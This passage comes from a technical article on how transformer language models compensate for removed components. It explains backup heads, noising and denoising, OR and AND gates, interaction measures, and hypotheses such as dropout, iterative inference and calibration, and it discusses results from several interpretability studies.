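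Rushing and Nanda count a component as erasing another's contribution only if it responds to that contribution. Opposite effects on a logit aren't enough, because an earlier component might cause one neuron to raise the logit and another to lower it, without either neuron affecting the other. Removing the first neuron would then leave the second unchanged.

### Offsets and takeovers

Rescaling, reduced suppression and backup heads can all leave the same margin after a removal. But the remaining evidence for the right answer comes from a different source in each case, as a version of the Colosseum example shows.

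| Mechanism | Head A, intact | Other support for "Rome" | Responding component | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.5 | none | 4.0 → 2.6 |
| Reduced suppression | 4.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 → 0 | 4.0 → 2.5 |
| Takeover | 4.0 | 0 | 0 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 2.5 |

Rescaling multiplies the margin that the other components produce, so it can't supply an answer they lack. If head A had supplied the whole margin, the rescaled margin would be 1.05 × 0 = 0. If the other components favoured "Paris", rescaling would make the model more confident in "Paris".

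In reduced suppression, a later component does change, but it adds no evidence for "Rome". The remaining 2.5 comes from other components that were already supplying it, so this kind of self-repair depends on redundancy. In a takeover, the evidence comes from a component that was not supplying it before. Backup heads in GPT-2 small come closest to this, although they already made a third of their final contribution in the intact network.

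The freezing test can't distinguish a takeover from reduced suppression, because the margin falls to 0 whether the suppressing component is held at −2.5 or the backup is held at 0. Both responses are functional. A researcher can separate them by removing the responding component as well as head A. Removing the suppressing component leaves the margin unchanged because that component now outputs nothing, while removing the backup lowers the margin by 2.5 because the backup is supplying the whole answer.

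Gong and colleagues' measurements include this test for the backup heads. As described earlier, the more they weakened the name movers, the more removing a backup reduced the margin. The same happened when they removed the name movers one after another. This is direct evidence that the backups contribute more to the margin when the name movers are missing, and their contribution grows gradually.

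A group's total contribution can't show which mechanism is responsible. When the name movers were removed from GPT-2 small, the total for the 133 other heads rose from −0.773 to +0.392. Heads may have switched from opposing the answer to supplying it, or some may have supported the right name throughout but been outweighed by the suppressing heads until then. In the second case, the total would become positive without any head taking over. Telling these cases apart requires the contributions of individual heads.

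Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that the models were repairing themselves on purpose. They now consider the repair due to normalisation a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream, and suspect that other apparent repairs may be side effects too. The backup name movers are better evidence of a real takeover because they can also copy names in other settings.

### Evidence from newer models

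Gong and colleagues extended their work to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the token that came next. The test used random tokens, so the models could not rely on facts or grammar. For each model, they removed a set of induction heads, selected the heads whose importance grew most, and added those heads to the original circuit.

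In all eight models, the selected heads made the circuit more complete than a random set of the same size did. This is some evidence that the response to a removal isn't limited to GPT-2 small or to names. It also qualifies Rushing and Nanda's informal observation in 2024 that induction heads didn't seem to benefit from self-repair.

Gong and colleagues selected heads whose importance grew, but adding these heads to the circuit worked better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. The next-strongest heads were also important to the task, so some of the remaining function may come from heads that were already performing induction in the intact network. The experiment measures how well a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour rather than the percentage of repair, so its results can't be compared directly with the 70% in Chinchilla.

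## How is redundancy found when single removals show nothing?

In GPT-2 small, researchers knew which heads to remove and which others might respond. In a less familiar network, a researcher might remove every component in turn and find that removing head A doesn't reduce performance, and neither does removing head B. The two heads may not contribute to the answer, or each may be able to supply all of it. Single removals give the same result in both cases, so the researcher has to remove components together, or start from a run in which the answer is missing and see which components bring it back.

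### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, noising puts a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the normal ("clean") prompt, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts the component's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, and use AND and OR gates to show why.

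Suppose the clean prompt is the Colosseum prompt, with a margin of 4.0 for "Rome", and the corrupted prompt names no landmark and has a margin of 0. Heads A and B both feed a later component C, which writes the answer. In an OR gate, C adds 4.0 if it receives the right signal from either head. In an AND gate, it needs the right signal from both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate, in which the two heads' contributions sum. In this example, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 2.5. The table gives the margin after each intervention.

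| Gate | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Noising one head at a time finds both inputs to the AND gate but neither input to the OR gate, because the other head still supplies the signal. Denoising one head at a time does the reverse. Either method finds both inputs to the ADDER.

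Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort the connections in a network. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER. This takes two searches instead of testing every combination of components. But the two searches need comparable cut-offs. If a head contributes 1.5, and the researcher counts effects above 1.0 under noising but only those above 2.0 under denoising, an ADDER connection will look like part of an AND gate.

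Denoising also favours components near the end of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", since its clean output already reflects the output of earlier components. Likewise, denoising C in the Colosseum example restores the full 4.0, although C is not an alternative to A or B.

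### Why circuits leave out one branch

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. A greedy search, for example, tries removing each connection and keeps it only if the removal does damage. Removing the first branch of an OR gate does no damage, so the search deletes it. The second branch is now the only one left, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but contains only one branch of the gate, and which one depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason why circuits differ between runs.

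The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains every connection in its AND and ADDER gates, but only one connection from each OR gate. In a toy example, the output is the sum of two parts, (A₁ AND A₂) and (A₃ OR A₄). Suppose that each part contributes 2.0 to the margin. A circuit made of A₁, A₂ and A₃ performs the task perfectly on its own. If a researcher removes that circuit from the network, half the margin remains because A₄, a redundant component that the circuit search missed, still produces the second part.

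Gradient methods do even worse on OR gates. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in one component while the others stay normal. As long as B supplies the signal, a small change in A has no effect, so A's gradient is zero, and the same is true of B. According to Chen and colleagues, noising searches that rely on gradient estimates therefore miss both branches of an OR gate, whereas a greedy search finds one.

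In the language models tested with this method, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function. AND gates more often joined paths that performed different functions, all of them necessary.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This works if both heads are active in the intact network, but a dormant backup behaves differently under denoising. Philosophers distinguish two similar cases in everyday causation. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, they overdetermine the break. If the first stone breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame a moment later, the first pre-empts the second. In both cases the window would have broken without the first stone, so asking what would have happened without it does not identify it as a cause.

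Two active heads overdetermine the answer when each supplies all of it. A dormant backup supplies the answer only when the main head is missing. Suppose that head A supplies 4.0 of the margin and head B supplies nothing, but B would supply 4.0 if A were missing. Noising either head leaves the margin at 4.0, and noising both lowers it to 0, as in the OR gate. Denoising A restores 4.0, but denoising B restores nothing, because B supplies nothing in the clean run, and the researcher copies that output into the corrupted run. Denoising one head at a time therefore finds A but misses its backup.

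One way to handle pre-emption is to keep the second stone's actual behavior fixed while removing the first stone. If the second stone never touched the glass, the window survives, so the first stone caused the break. The freezing test on GPT-2 small uses the same logic. This approach doesn't help with overdetermination, where only removing both heads shows that the answer depends on them.

Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which Aaron Mueller identifies pre-emption and non-transitivity as two problems that prevent researchers from recovering a circuit's key mechanisms. In non-transitivity, A affects B and B affects the answer, but changing A does not change the answer.

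### Measuring interactions

The simplest numerical test for redundancy compares a joint removal with two single ones. The pairwise interaction is

I(A, B) = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B

where each loss is the drop in the margin. The table applies it to three pairs of heads with an intact margin of 4.0.

| Pair | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
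|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (OR) | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |
| Independent (ADDER) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Complementary (AND) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

"Independent" only means that the effects add up. The two heads may still carry the same information, but removing either one lowers the margin, so single removals can find them. A positive interaction identifies the harder case, in which one head makes the other unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether both heads were active in the intact network.

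The result also depends on the metric. Suppose heads A and B each add 2.5 to the margin and the rest of the network subtracts 1.0. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1.5 and a right answer, while removing both leaves −1.0 and a wrong one. The heads' effects on the margin add exactly, so their interaction is 0. But measured by accuracy, the two heads look like an OR gate, because only removing both changes the answer. This could partly explain the much larger loss from joint removal in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, which measured accuracy.

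Interactions also affect experiments that patch only one component. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a much larger effect from denoising than from noising. An OR gate produces this pattern, since restoring the head alone recovers much of the behavior but corrupting it alone does little damage. A researcher who used only noising would have measured the head's effect minus what other heads compensated for.

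Joint removal gives a clear sign of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, a preprint by Kendiukhov (2026), reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov removed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many parts, each active only some of the time. He chose features mostly from the same biological pathway and measured how much removing them changed features in a later layer. The effect of removing two features together was about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same pathway, the ratio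 was 0.59. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of 1.48 and removing three an effect of 1.77.

Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed, but these ratios don't show that any of the features can take over from another. If they could, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of the single removals, as it did in GPT-2 small. In Kendiukhov's measurements, which covered eight sets of three features, this happened in only 7 of 5,000. An AND gate also produces a joint effect below the sum. So can a limit in the measure, because once one removal has reduced a later feature to zero, a second can't lower it further. The features may still carry overlapping information. Kendiukhov also measured changes inside the network rather than in its behaviour.

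### Removing two parts and restoring one

Another approach is to remove two components and see how much of the loss disappears when one of them returns. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, adapted this from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then reintroduce it or a substitute. Their 781-million-parameter language model has four parallel residual streams instead of one, with learned connections that mix them at every layer. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence from the intact output. They then restored one stream and calculated

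recovery from restoring i = 1 − KL(only j missing) / KL(i and j missing)

Averaged over layers, restoring stream 0 while stream 2 was missing recovered 80.6% of the loss, and restoring stream 2 while stream 0 was missing recovered 74.8%. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the two streams are redundant. Recovery was less equal for streams 1 and 3, at 82.4% when stream 3 was restored and 66.6% when stream 1 was. Peng and colleagues found no pair of streams that was enough only when both were present.

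These percentages are closely related to the pairwise interaction. If the losses simply added up, the two recoveries would total 100%, because each stream would recover exactly its own share. The amount above 100% is the interaction as a share of the joint loss. For streams 0 and 2, the total is 155%, and for streams 1 and 3, it is 149%. The other four pairs total between 138% and 144%. By this measure every pair has a substantial positive interaction, and the unequal pair has nearly as much as the equal one. (This is approximate, since the published figures are averages over layers.)

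But a positive interaction in KL divergence is weaker evidence of redundancy than one in the margin. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose removing either stream shifts the same logits by the same small amount, and removing both shifts them by twice as much. The effects then add in the logits, and neither stream can replace the other. Yet the joint KL divergence is four times that of a single removal, so restoring either stream recovers 75%. The figures for streams 0 and 2 are not far from this. These streams may well be redundant, but showing it would require repeating the test with a metric in which independent effects add.

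### Finding a dormant backup

A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs to test, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets in all. If researchers know some of the heads that perform a task, they can avoid most of this work by removing those heads and then testing each remaining head once.

Gong and colleagues call their version of this conditional co-ablation. For a set S of known heads and a candidate head u, the score is

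score(u) = size of the effect of removing u when S is already missing − size of the effect of removing u from the intact network

They measure size by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token. This measure doesn't require a right answer, so it works on tasks without a defined margin.

In the self-repair version of the Colosseum example, removing B leaves the margin unchanged while A is present but lowers it by 2.5 once A is missing, so B's effect grows by 2.5. The growth is 0 for an irrelevant head, whose removal never changes the margin, and for a head that always supplies 2.5, whose removal lowers the margin by 2.5 in both cases. The score is meant to find heads that become more important, rather than all important heads.

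Measurements on the intact network cannot always find such heads. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations and gradients, and neither has an effect when removed alone. Any score based on those quantities must rank the two equally, so telling them apart requires removing S.

When S contains the three name movers, a candidate head can interact with one, two or all three of them, which gives seven interaction terms. Removing S changes the candidate's effect on the logits by the sum of these terms. The method can't separate the individual terms, but it needs only two measurements per candidate plus two that all the candidates share, or 284 for the 141 remaining heads.

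Gong and colleagues tested whether different scores rank the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above the other 133 heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
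| Attribution patching (AtP) | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Name movers missing | 0.758 |
| Change in AtP* | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

AtP estimates the effect of patching from gradients. Gong and colleagues cite two methods for correcting the distortions that self-repair causes in such estimates: AtP* and GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the network to account for interactions. On this task, the correction in AtP* raised the AUC by only 0.015. Comparing AtP* before and after removing the name movers raised it by a further 0.273. The main problem was therefore that the backups had little effect to measure until the name movers were gone, rather than that the gradients were inaccurate.

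The result also depended on which heads were removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in their depth in the network, the damage their removal caused, and how much their removal changed the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups weren't simply heads that respond to any large disturbance.

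An AUC of 0.941 still allows many false positives near the top of the list, because the backups are rare. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP* and about 0.06 for a random ranking. The test also favours methods that compare the model before and after a removal. Scoring each head by the change in its direct effect on the two names gave an AUC of 0.971, but this is close to how researchers originally identified the backups.

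### Does adding the backups complete the circuit?

A circuit that includes the backups should respond to losing the name movers as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers from the full model and from the circuit running on its own, with heads outside the circuit replaced by their averages. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between how much the margin falls in each case.

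| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Main circuit without backups | 0.474 |
| Main circuit plus eight random heads | 0.499 |
| Published circuit, including backups | 0.300 |
| Main circuit plus the top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.236 |
| Main circuit plus the top eight by effect after removal | 0.181 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the gap, but the last method reduces it more. That method selects any head with a large effect once the name movers are removed, including heads that were already important before the removal. So a small gap doesn't show that the added heads are the backups.

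Gong and colleagues also removed each set of heads along with the name movers, and compared the model's output with its output after removing the name movers and the known backups. The KL divergence was 0.17 for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 0.46 for those chosen by effect after removal. Removing the latter set also did more damage on unrelated text. The margin separated the methods less clearly, differing from the known-backup result by 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. Most of the evidence that conditional co-ablation finds the right heads therefore comes from the model's full output.

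The method's success on the known backups may not carry over to other kinds of repair. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests on four types of heads. In each test, they removed a main set of heads, then froze each candidate to measure its repair. The ranking by conditional co-ablation correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The ranking is therefore a weak guide to which heads do most of the repair in those cases. The method also needs a known set to remove, so it can't find two redundant heads if researchers haven't identified either.

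### Searching again without the circuit

One way to look for a second circuit for the same task is to remove the first and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tried this on circuits that help four models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing. The original circuits restored 86 to 92% of the difference between such prompts. When the researchers removed a circuit's connections and searched again, the best new circuits restored at most 0.04%. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, new circuits restored 1.6 to 5.6%.

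This is evidence against a second compact circuit that the same search could find, but the preprint acknowledges that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections. The search is also poorly suited to finding dormant backups, because it scores a circuit by copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and copying has little effect for a backup that is silent in the clean run.

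Two circuits may also share their first steps. The MLP block in the first layer is among the most important components in all four models. Removing its connections may cut off information that a backup would need, and the second search would then fail even if the later layers contained an alternative. Repeating the search with these early connections left in place would be useful.

Removing the top 20 connections from the full model was more informative. It reduced the restored difference to between 1.4% and 5.6%, whereas removing other sets of 20 high-ranked connections left at least 58%. If a backup could have taken over from the top 20 connections, much more of the function should have remained.

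### Testing every subset

For a small group of components, researchers can test every combination. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them in his second experiment. He used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is "Scar", and the intermediate step is "Simba". He replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

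He ran this on 32 combinations of question and model, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never did. Fewer neurons were usually enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subsets had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough.

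In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the answer.

| Model | Cases in which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Cases with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Patching either subset may change the answer from "Scar" because the model's margin for that answer was small. If the margin is 2.0 and each subset can lower it by 3.0, patching either one will change the answer even though their effects add. The subsets don't behave like backups for each other, as in an OR gate, because if either could supply "Scar" alone, patching only one of them would leave the answer unchanged.

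The measurements mostly support this explanation. The summed effects of single neurons accounted for 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, though rounding errors could have hidden smaller ones. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

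The subsets may still be interchangeable in another sense, since either can introduce enough information about "Simba" to make the model prefer it. But part of the effect was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85 to 92% of its original value. Yavuz also selected the neurons mostly by their individual effects, so he was unlikely to find neurons that only matter in combination. His results show that more than one set of neurons can often change an answer, but they don't show that the network has a backup.

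### Removing a direction

When many units carry the same information, removing any small group may have almost no effect. An alternative is to remove the information itself, if it corresponds to a single direction in activation space. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction and x is the layer's output, the researcher replaces x with

x′ = x − (x · d) d

This removes the part of the output that lies along d, regardless of which units produced it.

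Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared removing single units with removing directions from a layer's output. The test used a language model with 125 million parameters, in which units that compute explicit logical operations, such as "A and B" or "A and not B", replaced part of each MLP block. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit of the model's prediction loss. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

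Oskin concludes that single units are redundant and that researchers should remove directions instead. The results show that the model uses these distinctions, but a loss 148 times that from removing a random direction can still be small in absolute terms, since removing one random direction out of several hundred may do almost nothing. Even if a direction is important, a particular unit may not be one of its main sources. The unit could respond to function words and contribute very little to how the model uses them. Removing larger and larger groups of units that write along the direction would test whether they are redundant. If they are, the loss should stay small at first and then rise sharply.

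Oskin did remove larger groups, but by layer rather than by direction. Removing all the logical units from all 12 layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, compared with about 3.5 for the sum of the increases from removing one layer's units at a time. The interaction of about +1.7 nats suggests that the layers partly compensate for each other. The first layer was an exception, because removing its logical units alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats. As a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats. Much of the damage from the joint removal may therefore come from the number of units removed, not from anything specific to the logical ones.

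## Why do trained networks compensate for damage at all?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower the intact network's prediction loss, and nobody ablates the model while it is in use. Capacity that matters only after a removal should therefore bring no benefit, which is why McGrath and colleagues pointed out that the Hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters. The explanation may be that something in training favors networks that survive damage, or that the compensation is a by-product of computations that are useful in the intact network.

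An invented example shows how training could reward compensation. Three networks each give "Rome" a margin of 4.0 when intact. With only two possible answers, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e^−margin). In the last column, training drops each head independently on 10% of runs.

| Design | Loss, no removals | Loss, heads sometimes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A supplies 4.0 alone | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| A and B supply 2.0 each | 0.018 | 0.044 |
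| A supplies 4.0, and B takes over if A is missing | 0.018 | 0.025 |

The three designs are equally good when no components are removed, so nothing favours the third. If some are removed, redundancy halves the loss and a backup lowers it further.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at every step. When Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers, they suggested that dropout had caused them by optimising the model to tolerate failing parts, but they did not test this hypothesis.

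The usual form of dropout zeroes individual numbers, not whole heads, so the pressure to develop backup heads is weaker than in the table. Wang and colleagues also found that only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two mostly copy the wrong name.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. This is the main evidence against the hypothesis, and they concluded that the hypothesis was false. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but not that dropout has no influence where it is used. Comparing their Chinchilla model with GPT-2 small does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else, and the two studies removed different kinds of component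 on different tasks.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, grew steadily as the researchers fine-tuned a model on the names task. They guess that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit produced more backup heads, but say this needs further investigation. They measured the absolute amount of self-repair, which would also grow if the head's direct effect grew while the network kept repairing the same fraction of it.

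### Damage during training

McGrath and colleagues proposed an alternative called "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network with a backup would lose less performance when this happens, even though the backup is useless after training. They stressed that this was a conjecture.

The benefit of a backup depends on how often components break. In the example above, a backup saves 0.061 when heads fail on 10% of runs, but only about 0.0007 when they fail on 0.1%. Natural dropout can therefore explain backups only if components break often or keeping a backup has almost no downside.

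Some components lose their roles during training. The preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks how Pythia models choose the verb in sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are" over the course of training. In Pythia-1B, accuracy was fairly stable, at 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% after the last of 143,000. Two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a third did so later, but many of the same neurons detected the number throughout.

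Natural dropout requires this kind of turnover, but the change may have been gradual, with the new head taking over before the old ones declined. Yao and colleagues also found that the circuit usually became more concentrated. They counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject it took to account for at least half of the behaviour, both when ablated and when swapped between sentences. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but returned to 41 by step 50,000. In the final model, 18 neurons and one head carried most of the signal.

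If training kept rewarding backup components, a shrinking circuit would be surprising. However, the ranking relies on activations and gradients in the intact network, which cannot detect a dormant backup. Yao and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so their results show little more than that the conditions for natural dropout might exist.

### Iterative inference

The other explanations don't assume that training rewards surviving damage. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose the correct margin is 4.0, the stream starts at 0, and each of ten layers closes 30% of the remaining gap. The first layer adds 1.2, the second adds 0.84, and the final margin is 3.89. If a researcher deletes the first layer, the other nine still reach 3.84. The direct effect of the deletion is −1.2 and the total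 effect is about −0.05, so the later layers repair 96% of the loss by following the same rule as before, though none of them is a backup.

Rushing and Nanda describe a way for attention heads to compensate. An early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, needs to be done. The first head that can do the task does it, and its output signals that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the first signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it.

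Rushing and Nanda tested this hypothesis by adding a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads. If the output signals that the task is done, the head should then do less. As predicted, the direct effect of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium fell further as they added more of its output. But some heads did more and others showed a mixture, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda call the evidence preliminary. They also point to tasks that the hypothesis fits badly, such as one in which GPT-2 small works out which name to avoid in several steps. Those steps depend on one another, so a later layer can't easily redo a missing one.

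The iterative inference hypothesis also has a more basic problem, which is that it doesn't by itself explain why several components have the same ability. A later layer can correct an error only if it can work out the answer itself. If head A were the only component that connected the Colosseum with Rome, no later layer could make up for its removal. The backup name movers suggest one explanation. They copy names on other text, which would be reason enough for training to keep them, even if they never compensated for an ablation.

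Deleting whole layers gives some indirect support. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that deleting any single layer except the first barely increased a transformer's prediction error. Lad and colleagues, who deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, found that models with more layers tolerated this better, as one would expect if each layer makes a smaller correction. They propose four stages:

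1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into units with meaning in context.
2. The next layers build up features relevant to the task.
3. From about halfway, components increasingly push towards particular next words.
4. The last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed.

Iterative inference fits the third stage best and the first stage badly. Layers in the first stage have no draft answer to improve, and their tiny direct effects in McGrath and colleagues' model suggest that they prepare material for other layers. The stages are themselves a hypothesis, and tolerance of deletion could equally come from redundancy or from layers that contribute little on most text.

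### Corrections that are useful anyway

Reduced suppression can also arise without any reward for surviving damage, as long as training favours components that oppose earlier ones for some other reason. In the preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such opposition throughout ordinary runs. They compared the directions of different layers' outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

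Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it weakened the opposition almost in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. This suggests that the apparent repair is an extreme case of a response that was already present, but they caution that such extreme changes never occur in normal use and that a separate mechanism could be responsible.

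This opposition is learned. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes those that don't fit. After the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might leave only "million". They didn't test this explanation. Part of the response may also restore nothing useful, because some directions are cancelled almost completely in ordinary runs, as in the erasure case of McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

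GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively connect its absence to dropout after the attention and MLP blocks. If they are right, dropout discourages one source of apparent compensation, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest. Two families are too few to settle whether dropout is responsible, and GPT-2 small still compensates in other ways.

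Calibration more clearly explains why training would favour components that oppose earlier ones. Suppose earlier layers favour one of two words by a logit margin of 6.5 on every prompt of a certain kind, giving it a probability of 0.9985, but that word is right only 98% of the time. The average loss is 0.13. A later component that subtracts 2.5 from the margin lowers the probability to 0.98 and the loss to 0.10. Training would favour this component even if no part of the network ever failed. Copy suppression is a real example, since it improves predictions on ordinary text. Normalisation offsets damage simply by rescaling whatever is left.

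Ahmad and colleagues make the most general case for the by-product view. They varied the strength λ of the true-or-false signal in the main neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and fitted each later component's contribution to the verdict with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Rescaling by the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses checked. Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% is much higher, but it is a share of the direct effect on single logits, while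 the 4.5% is a share of later components' responses in a margin.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a line with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the known backups oppose the right answer all along, and that removing the name movers only lifts this opposition. A negative slope doesn't establish this, because a head that contributes 0.5 with the name movers present and 1.5 without them also has a negative slope, yet it supports the right answer throughout. Gong and colleagues' measurements of the backups look more like this kind of gradual takeover.

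A straight line also can't show why the response exists, because either dropout or calibration could train a component to respond in proportion to what is missing.

### Larger models have more substitutes

Spare capacity might simply accumulate as networks grow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, a preprint, measure how well one attention head could stand in for another in the same layer. They remove head i, multiply head j's output by whatever factor works best on that input, and calculate

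conditional functional substitutability = 1 − (KL with i removed and j rescaled) / (KL with i removed)

If removing i causes a KL divergence of 0.10 and rescaling j reduces it to 0.06, the value is 0.4, meaning j recovers 40% of the damage. The values for the best substitute for each head are then averaged.

| Qwen2.5 model | Best of all other heads in the layer | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
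| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Larger models have more heads per layer, and the best of many candidates tends to beat the best of a few. With two candidates at every model size, the increase from the smallest model to the largest is 0.11 instead of 0.17, about a third less. The remaining increase suggests that individual heads also become better substitutes as models grow.

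These values show what another head could supply if something increased its output. They don't measure self-repair, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't respond to each other's removal, and because the researcher picks the factor.

Chen, Li and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models of different widths and depths. Increasing the width by half raised substitutability from 0.213 to 0.252, while increasing the depth by half raised it only to 0.215. They conclude that depth adds more independent functions. But their wider models also have more heads per layer, and so more candidates for substitution. With two candidates each, the wider and deeper models both score 0.133, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of candidates.

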